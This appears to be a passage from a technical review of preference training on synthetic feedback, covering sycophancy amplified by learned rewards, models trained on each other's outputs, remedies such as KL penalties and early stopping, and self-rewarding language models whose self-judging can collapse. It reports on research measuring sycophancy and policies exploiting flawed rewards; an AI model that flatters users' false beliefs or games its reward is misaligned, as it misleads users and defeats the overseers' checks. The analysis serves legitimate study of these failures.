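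The two-grasp arithmetic shows how such a bias grows. If a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers and the learned reward favors agreement by 0.5, agreement rises to 29% after one round and 75% after five. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model almost never agrees, because there are then few agreeing answers to select. This holds for a single mild update, but after ten rounds a model that initially agreed 1% of the time would still reach 60%.

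One experiment measured how common the bias toward agreement is by adding a wrong hint to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The rate was slightly higher when the user instead challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?".

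As expected from the averages, sycophancy under best-of-$n$ sampling rose with $n$ on questions where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't mean preference training must raise sycophancy overall, since the reward favored correction on most questions. In the one reported comparison, a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its starting version.

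They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would prevent the increase: subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief. If every agreeing answer scored 0.5 more than every correcting one, the penalty would be 0.5. They haven't tested this in training. Applying the penalty requires a program that can recognize agreement, including agreement by omission, and a policy trained against that program could learn to exploit its mistakes. The method also works only for a known bias, so a developer could use it to equalize the two grasps only after discovering that the reward favors the left edge.

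### Models that train on each other's outputs

The single loop assumes that a policy trains only on its own rollouts. On the web, one model's outputs can end up in another's training data, and a company might pool rollouts from robots in many homes. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied two models that train on a mixture of real data, ordinary synthetic data and synthetic data that people have selected. They found that more human selection for a model brings it closer to what its own users want in the long run if it is the only model, but can move it further away if there are two.

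Their proof first requires the two models to converge. They do so if both use enough real data in every round and their losses meet some standard smoothness conditions, which neural networks generally don't. The proof then derives how a slightly larger share of selected data would shift each model from the point of convergence.

More selection can then backfire in two ways. The selected data may include outputs chosen by the other model's users, who want something different. Or the data may move the model in the right direction at first, but this change alters the other model, whose outputs then have a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

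To illustrate the second way with numbers, suppose one model writes captions for images and another makes images from captions. More human selection makes the captions more accurate by 0.5 but less detailed by 1. The image model depends on that detail, so its images become less accurate by 0.9. The caption model learns from those images and loses 0.9 in accuracy, for a net change of −0.4. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with two matrices, but with their numbers, repeated training would move the models away from the stable point. Their conclusion doesn't depend on that example, since the effect also occurs in pairs of models that do settle at a stable point.

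One experiment used two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. One model's users preferred warm colors and the other's preferred cool colors. Each round used 8,000 images per model, half real and half selected. In later runs, the warm model received 2,000 more selected images per round, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%, and the amount of exchange between the models varied from run to run.

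When no more than 30% of the warm model's synthetic data came from the cool model, the extra selection improved its alignment with its users. In a setting with a larger share, the extra selection made alignment worse because the added images included more that people had chosen for being cool. The added images also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%. When both models depended heavily on each other, neither did well, and more selection made little difference.

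Preference data is more useful when it records who made each selection. Suppose robots in two homes share their rollouts, and one family wants bags held by the edge while the other wants a firm grip in the middle. A label showing that a person approved a grasp is of little use without a record of which person.

### Remedies and their costs

A developer can stop early, penalize distance from the starting policy, or mix in real data. The comparison below applies these three remedies to the two-grasp example with many candidates, using a penalty with $\beta = 1$ and real data split equally between the two grasps.

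| Training | Share of A after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 99% |
| Stop after two rounds | 73% |
| Penalty for distance from the starting policy | 62% |
| Real data as half of every round's training data | 61% |

Stopping early is easy to implement, but the developer has to know when to stop. The learned reward doesn't show this, because it keeps rising. With 15 graded test runs, as on Tian and colleagues' robot, a fall in the success rate from 80% to 67% is a difference of two runs and could easily be chance. By the time the decline is clear, the best policy is several rounds old, so the developer should save every version. Grades also miss a loss of variety, which the developer could detect without the user by counting how often each kind of grasp occurs.

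The penalty's strength over many rounds depends on which policy it is measured against. If every round of RLHF or DPO uses the previous round's policy as its frozen copy, each round can move the policy further, and after $t$ rounds the penalty is effectively only $\beta/t$. If the frozen copy is always the starting policy, the changes don't accumulate, and A stays at 62%. Even then, the penalty can fail in DPO when the higher-scoring rollout always wins, because the loss keeps falling as the two rollouts' probabilities move apart, and only the end of training limits the change.

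KL divergence is also a crude measure of harm. Removing B entirely moves the policy by only $\log 2$, or 0.69, about as far as choosing the best of four answers. A KL limit loose enough to allow substantial improvement would therefore allow this loss too. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and didn't produce a higher gold reward at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* reports that adjusting the strength of the penalty during training gives better results than ordinary DPO. But adjusting the penalty can't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones if the learned reward scores them alike.

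Real data also preserves what the starting policy did, including the behavior the user wants to get rid of. If only 20% of the original demonstrations show a good grasp, and the original demonstrations make up half of the training data, a policy that imitates the data can't exceed 60% good grasps, even if every synthetic example is perfect. The developer could keep only the good demonstrations, but picking them out takes new human judgments.

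Of these remedies, only fresh human rankings of the policy's current rollouts can correct the reward itself. One comparison between a tearing grasp and an edge grasp, made after the first round, would expose a mistake in the reward that the original 20 rankings did not cover. Christiano and colleagues kept their policy from exploiting the reward this way. But 20 new rankings before each of five rounds would add up to 100, as many as Tian and colleagues used to train a policy on human labels alone, so the synthetic rankings would save the user little effort.

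The new rankings also have to come early. After ten rounds in the two-grasp example, a set of seven rollouts from one scene would include a right-edge grasp less than 5% of the time. Otherwise, the user would be comparing only left-edge grasps, and her rankings could not bring the right-edge grasp back. Including some rollouts from earlier rounds in the comparisons avoids this, but it uses some of a small number of rankings on behavior that the policy now rarely produces.

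## Training the judge on its own rankings

Outside correction is even harder when one model writes answers, ranks them and trains on those rankings, because every update to the policy also changes the judge. The evidence on this setup comes from language models.

### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan and colleagues, who proposed this loop, started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained it on two sets of examples. One set contained 3,200 prompts with human-written answers. The other contained 1,630 examples of grading, which they produced by having a version of the model grade human-written answers and keeping the gradings that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

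Each later round has five steps:

1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the program averages the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades become a training pair, unless they tie.
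5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the updated model writes and grades the answers in the next round.

The win rates in the table come from GPT-4, which compared each version's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts. The last column gives the share of pairs of human-written answers that the model ranked in the same order as people did.

| Round | Win rate | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
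|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human examples only) | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and graders tend to favor long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which version had written each answer, and the later versions again did better, though people can favor long answers too.

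*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports results for a version of the same loop that controls answer length. Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.9% to 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, with a gain of only 0.6 points in the last round. Average length stayed near 2,000, so self-rewarding can improve answers without making them longer.

Other models stopped improving sooner. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3 went through one round of ordinary DPO and then graded its own answers for three rounds. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8% and then fell to 16.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse in both later rounds. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the decline.

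Self-rewarding accounts for little of the improvement in Yuan and colleagues' judge. The model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs before it saw any grading examples and on 78.7% after training on them. The two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3 points. The grading instructions mattered far more. With a different set, agreement before any training on grading was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

Although the model's own grades supplied the training pairs, their loop also used an outside judge. During DPO, they saved a version of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a model from another company, compare its answers with those of the previous version. They used these comparisons to decide when to stop, so a round could end before the policy got worse.

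### How well a model judges its own answers

The agreement figures in the table are also limited because people wrote all the answers in the test, and a model might grade those well but still misjudge its own. One reason to expect this is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs more than their quality justifies. If people choose a model's answers over a rival's in 50 of 100 comparisons and the model chooses them in 65, its self-preference is 15 percentage points. If people also choose them in 65, the model's answers are better than the rival's and its self-preference is zero.

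In a self-rewarding loop, all the candidates come from the same model, so a bonus from the judge distorts their ranking only if it varies between them. Suppose the judge gives higher grades to answers that the model is especially likely to write, such as ones that repeat a common misconception. Those answers win more pairs, training makes them more likely, and in the next round they may get a larger bonus.

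Zhu and colleagues measured how accurately models judge what they currently write. They define *self-reward fidelity* as

$$\mathrm{SRF} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\right]$$

Here $y$ is the current model's answer to prompt $x$, $r$ is the score the model gives it, and $o$ is the score from a trusted evaluator. Both scores run from 0 to 1. If the model scores an answer at 0.9 and the evaluator scores it at 0.6, that answer contributes 0.7 to fidelity. When every score is 0 or 1, fidelity is the share of answers on which the model and the evaluator agree.

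Their most detailed experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and a set of questions that test safety. GPT-5 was the trusted evaluator, and answer quality was the share of answers it accepted. In each round, the model wrote five answers to every question, judged them and trained on the resulting pairs. After three rounds, quality had risen from 89.9% to 92.2% and fidelity from 84.8% to 91.1%.

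The judge's fidelity was 84.8%, but 89.9% of the answers were good, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored higher while producing no rankings. Fidelity also rises automatically when a lenient judge's policy improves, so it means little unless the share of good answers is reported with it.

To test how much error the loop could tolerate, Zhu and colleagues reversed some of the model's correct judgments in the first round only. Reversing 5% of them lowered the starting fidelity to 80.6%, and reversing 15% lowered it to 72.1%. After this shared first update, they continued training in two ways. Either the updated model judged its own new answers, or a frozen copy of the original model judged them. The table gives the change in answer quality in percentage points. The first-round change is calculated from their other figures.

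| Starting fidelity | Round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3, changing judge | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge | All three rounds, changing judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | 0.0 to −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | 0.0 to −0.1 | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 | −78.3 |

The second row is the most worrying. The first round's update damaged the judge even though it improved the answers, so a developer who checked only the answers would have had every reason to continue. The damaged judge's labels then made the answers worse in later rounds.

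The frozen-judge column shows that most of the later decline came from changes in the judge, but not that freezing a poor judge is safe. Zhu and colleagues corrupted the labels, not the judge, so the frozen copy had the original fidelity of 84.8% and supplied uncorrupted labels from the second round onward. A judge that was right only 72% of the time without any corruption would have kept making its usual mistakes after being frozen.

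A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, collapsed without any corrupted labels. It started with almost the same answer quality as the larger model, 88.6%, but a fidelity of only 71.8%. After three rounds on ordinary prompts, its quality had fallen to 45.4% and its fidelity to 44.4%. When Zhu and colleagues corrected about 30% of its wrong judgments at the start, it improved for a round or two and then leveled off.

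Size alone doesn't explain the collapse, since Qwen-3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, improved on the same task. Qwen-3-4B also improved slightly on a set of reasoning questions, where its starting fidelity was 78.5%, whereas Llama-3.1-8B got worse on the safety task after starting at 76.3%. The threshold depends on the model and the task, so a developer can't take it from someone else's experiment. The threshold also isn't sharp, since Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.2 points in the last two rounds when its starting fidelity was 67.8%, less than it lost when it started at 72.1%. Zhu and colleagues also found that altered training prompts can cause collapse, even in models that are stable on ordinary prompts.

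The experiments show how lenient a judge can become toward its own answers, though they don't measure self-preference directly, because the models never graded anyone else's. In the run that started at 17.0% fidelity, GPT-5 rejected 88.4% of the final answers, while the model agreed with GPT-5 on only 43.8% of all answers. Even if every agreement was about a bad answer, the model must have accepted at least 44.6% of all answers despite their being bad, or about half of the bad ones.

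People might draw the line between safe and unsafe answers differently than GPT-5 does. In one series of runs with another model, Zhu and colleagues also used a small safety classifier as the evaluator. This changed the final quality by at most 1 point and the final fidelity by at most 1.4. The results are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of GPT-5, but both evaluators could still disagree with people.

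A developer can roughly estimate fidelity from a few trusted labels. With 32 labels, Zhu and colleagues' estimates for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90.5%, against the full figure of 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Simple random sampling would give about 5 points, so a developer shouldn't rely on the smaller figure. In either case, they could detect a collapse with 32 labels but couldn't reliably distinguish 81% from 76%, where the results in the table diverge.

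### Why a bad update damages the judge

The same parameters produce both answers and grades, so an update meant for one also affects the other. Let $g_{\text{answer}}$ be the gradient of the loss on answers and $g_{\text{judge}}$ the gradient of the loss on judging. A small training step of size $\eta$ along the answer gradient changes the judging loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{judge}},\, g_{\text{answer}}\rangle$$

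Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_{\text{judge}}$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $g_{\text{answer}}$ = (1, 0.5). The inner product is 1.0, so a gradient step on the answer loss with step size 0.1 also lowers the judging loss by about 0.1, and training on answers improves the judge. If wrong labels change the answer gradient to (0.5, −1), the inner product is −0.5. The same step size raises the judging loss by about 0.05, and the next round of labels is likely to be worse.

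Zhu and colleagues computed these gradients in their models. The two mostly pointed in similar directions when the labels came from GPT-5, but in a run that was collapsing, the gradient from the model's own labels often pointed against the judging gradient. This supports the explanation, but their proof covers only a single small step and doesn't show how errors build up over several rounds.

### What the theory guarantees

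*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, repeated self-rewarding stabilizes and the influence of a poor starting model fades with each round. This seems hard to reconcile with the collapses described above, but the result concerns a different kind of judge and a different kind of success.

Their judge doesn't write out a grade. It scores an answer by how likely the current model is to produce it:

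$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

The policy from the previous round also serves as the reference for the KL penalty. By the formula behind DPO, the best new policy is then proportional to $\pi_t(y \mid x)\exp(r_t(y \mid x)/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, this is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^2$$

so each round squares the odds between any two answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some question 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer, and they rise to 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6. The table compares this with a judge frozen at the start, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 in every round.

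| Round | Wrong answer, changing judge | Wrong answer, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% |
| 3 | 96% | 84% |

Freezing the judge slows the process but doesn't change its direction. A smaller $\beta$ speeds it up, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the wrong answer would reach about 99% in a single round. The policy also loses variety much faster than it does under a fixed reward, because the judge's preference grows along with the policy's.

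The same arithmetic explains how self-rewarding can help. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 70% of questions, and the model gives that answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 54%. After three rounds, it gives its most common answer 96% of the time, and accuracy rises to about 69%. Accuracy can't exceed 70%, because squaring the odds never changes which answer is most common. If the most common answer were right on only 30% of questions, accuracy would fall from 46% to about 31%.

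Fu and colleagues prove results about confidence in the favorite. They summarize it with the *policy condition number*

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the favorite answer to prompt $x$. If the model always gives its favorite 60% of the time, $\kappa_t$ is 1.67. For long answers, the number can be enormous. A favorite answer of 100 words, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000 as a whole.

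Their first theorem shows that one round may not be enough. It counts a prompt as a failure if the updated model still gives its favorite answer at most half the time. For the hardest problems of this kind, the failure rate is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. If $\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|$ is 400, then 10,000 examples leave a failure rate of about 20%, and halving it takes four times as many. (These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.) A model that spreads its probability thinly over many answers therefore can't become confident in a single round without a great deal of data.

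The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. The share of prompts on which the model gives its favorite with a probability of at most $1 - \delta$ is, up to the same kinds of factors, no more than

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{(T-1)/2}}\right]$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its favorite on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favorite and the runner-up. Only the second term in the brackets depends on $\kappa_0$, and it shrinks quickly. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.25$, each extra round divides it by about 7.

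The second term shrinks with more rounds, but this matters less than Fu and colleagues suggest. By the definition of $c$, the starting model gives every favorite a probability of at least $c$, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, even after a single round, and all later rounds together can at most halve the total in the brackets. A starting model with very low confidence also makes $c$ small, which raises the first term, and more rounds don't reduce that term.

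More importantly, neither theorem refers to a correct answer. In the earlier example, the model that gives a wrong answer 96% of the time counts as more successful than the one that gives it 60% of the time. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Yet they also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, although it protects against indecision rather than bias.

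The two papers are compatible because Fu and colleagues describe when a model becomes confident, while Zhu and colleagues measure whether a trusted evaluator agrees with the model. Greater confidence improves the model's answers when the answers it prefers are mostly right, and makes errors more frequent when they are mostly wrong.

Sharpening alone can't explain the worst collapses, however. Llama-3.1-8B began with 89.9% good answers, so most of its most likely answers must have been good, and squaring the odds would have kept them the most likely. It ended at 11.6%, so training must have made bad answers more likely than good ones. This happened because the first labels were wrong and the updates then changed how the model judged later answers. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote an explicit verdict on each answer, so its judgments could change separately from the probabilities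 of the answers.

### Keeping the judge steady

Zhu and colleagues tested two remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. One keeps the starting model as a frozen judge, and the other, gradient projection, limits the part of each update that affects judging. Answer quality started at 89.9%, and the table shows it after three rounds.

| Training | Ordinary prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 92.2% | 74.5% |
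| Frozen judge | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Gradient projection | 91.9% | 85.2% |

Freezing the judge gave the best protection when the prompts were altered and lowered scores by less than a point when they weren't. But a frozen judge can't learn, and the judge was originally allowed to change so that it could. The frozen judge's fidelity on ordinary prompts stayed at 84.8%, while the changing judge reached 91.1%. A frozen judge also keeps its first errors. For Qwen-2.5-7B on altered prompts, quality fell from 86.6% to 79.1% in the first round with a frozen judge. Freezing stopped further decline, but quality had recovered only to 79.4% by the third round.

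A compromise is to let the judge change slowly. Suppose its parameters move a tenth of the way toward the policy's after each round. If a bad update shifts the policy in the first round and the policy stays there, the judge has moved 27% of the way after three rounds. This leaves more time to notice a problem, but the judge still ends up where the policy is. Zhu and colleagues describe Co-rewarding, a method that either uses such a slowly updated judge or rewards agreement across questions.

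#### Agreement across rounds

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between successive versions of the judge as a warning. It is designed for models of about 7 billion parameters, which are often too weak to write useful grades. The judge scores an answer by how much more likely the current model is to produce it than a reference model is. This score is the implied reward in DPO.

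If two answers are about equally good, small changes in the model can easily reverse their order. The program therefore ranks each set of answers with both the current model and the one from the previous round, and computes a consistency rate $C$ from how well the two rankings agree. It then trains on

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{current order}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{reversed order})$$

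With $C = 1$, this is ordinary DPO, and the loss keeps falling as the two answers' probabilities move further apart. With $C = 0.8$, the loss is lowest when the policy's implied probability for the winner is 80%, a reward gap of about 1.4. With $C = 0.5$, it is lowest when the gap is zero. Doubt about a pair therefore limits how far training on it can move the policy.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests on ordinary prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's quality fell from 88.6% to 56.4% with CREAM and to 45.4% with plain self-rewarding. With altered prompts, quality still declined with CREAM, but it ended higher than with plain self-rewarding in all eight combinations of model and alteration.

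$C$ can be high even when the judge is consistently wrong. If both versions of the judge favor a common misconception, they will agree perfectly, and $C$ will be close to 1. Wang and colleagues also prove that their basic procedure converges, but only because labeling and training both reduce the same loss. The model can therefore converge by agreeing fully with its own wrong labels.

#### Older and newer answers

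Temporal Self-Rewarding, another method that Zhu and colleagues discuss, builds each training pair from one answer by an older version of the model and one by a newer version. A model's answers become more alike with training, but an older answer is still likely to differ clearly from a newer one.

Ranking newer answers above older ones is useful only if the newer answers are better. In the collapsing runs, the older answer would often have been better, so this rule would have trained the model to give worse answers. Someone still has to check that the newer version of the model has improved.

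#### Updates that leave the judge alone

Gradient projection lets the model keep learning but reduces changes to its judgments. The program first selects 16 questions with answers from the starting model. For each, it computes the difference between the log-probabilities of the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe", and finds the directions in which a small change in the parameters would alter that difference. During training, it removes half of every update's component in those directions:

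$$\hat{\Delta} = \Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\,QQ^{\top}\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the planned change to the parameters and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover all the ones affecting the verdicts. If the planned change is (3, 4) and only the first parameter affects the verdicts, the program changes it to (1.5, 4). It recalculates the directions at the start of every round.

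The method helped Llama-3.2-3B the most. On ordinary prompts, the model's final quality was 84.4% instead of 45.4%, still slightly below its starting quality. For the three models that were already stable, the method lowered final quality by 0.2 to 0.3 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lengthened each round by about 2.4% and raised peak use of ordinary memory from about 2 to 15 gigabytes.

The method can't distinguish changes that would improve the judge from changes that would harm it. Zhu and colleagues checked the changes it removed against trusted labels, which the method doesn't use. On ordinary prompts, about 45% of what it removed, measured by squared size, would have improved the judge and 40% would have harmed it, with the rest unclear. On altered prompts, 15% would have improved the judge and 76% would have harmed it. The method is therefore most useful when training is going wrong.

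Projection also depends on choosing suitable questions. With 16 safety questions, it raised final quality on altered safety prompts by 10.7 points, but the same questions added only about 3 points when the model trained on general knowledge or reasoning. If the judge is wrong from the start, projection preserves its mistakes too.

#### An outside answer for comparison

None of these methods gives the model new information about which answers are good. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a little by asking a stronger model to answer each prompt once. The small model then writes several answers and scores them with the stronger model's answer for reference. With 1,000 prompts and eight answers to each, this takes 1,000 requests to the stronger model, whereas having it grade every answer would take about 8,000.

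The program subtracts the score that the small model gives the stronger model's answer from each candidate's score. It then turns the results into weights that add up to 1 and trains the small model to distribute its probability among its candidates to match those weights. Because the weights vary smoothly, a good answer that differs from the stronger model's needn't count as a complete failure.

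Kou and colleagues tested their method on tasks including writing and mathematics, and report better results than from imitating the stronger model or having it grade the answers. They also prove that the weights keep the candidates in the order of their scores. But the small model assigns those scores, so if it misreads the example, the weights will preserve its mistake. The example also reflects the stronger model's way of answering, which may not be the user's.

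### A robot with a separate judge

RAPL already has an outside example, the preferred video, and training the policy doesn't change its judge, so neither the collapse of a changing judge nor the fidelity thresholds apply to it. The frozen-judge runs are a closer comparison, though only partly reassuring. When most of the first-round labels were wrong, Llama-3.1-8B lost 29.5 points in that single update, and two rounds with an uncorrupted frozen judge didn't undo the loss. The exact numbers don't apply to a robot arm, but the first batch of labels is worth checking in either case.

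Self-reward fidelity also needs some adjustment, because RAPL's scores measure distance from a video and a user's grades of good and bad are on a different scale, so the difference between them would mean little. The natural substitute is label accuracy on rollouts from the current policy.

A developer could create the loop that RAPL avoids by, for example, letting the policy and the reward share one vision encoder to save memory. If DPO updates that encoder, every change to the robot's behavior can also change how the reward scores it. Suppose the first synthetic rankings favor well-lit grasps. Training the policy on them could make the shared features more sensitive to light, and the next rankings would depend on lighting even more. Keeping a frozen copy of the encoder for the reward prevents this.

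Refitting the encoder on synthetic rankings would also train the judge on its own rankings, even if the policy were a separate model. A large vision-language-action model that graded videos of its own grasps would be even more like the language-model experiments, because it would use the same parameters to act and to judge.

The least obvious risk is replacing the preferred video. After a successful round, a developer might use the robot's highest-scoring rollout as the new standard, since it shows the current robot in the current kitchen. Suppose the original video shows a grip 1 cm from the edge of the bag, and each round's best rollout grips it half a centimeter closer to the middle. After five replacements, the standard is a grip 3.5 cm from the edge. Each new video looks close to the one before, so the drift would be hard to see in the scores. Comparing every candidate with the original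 video as well would reveal it.
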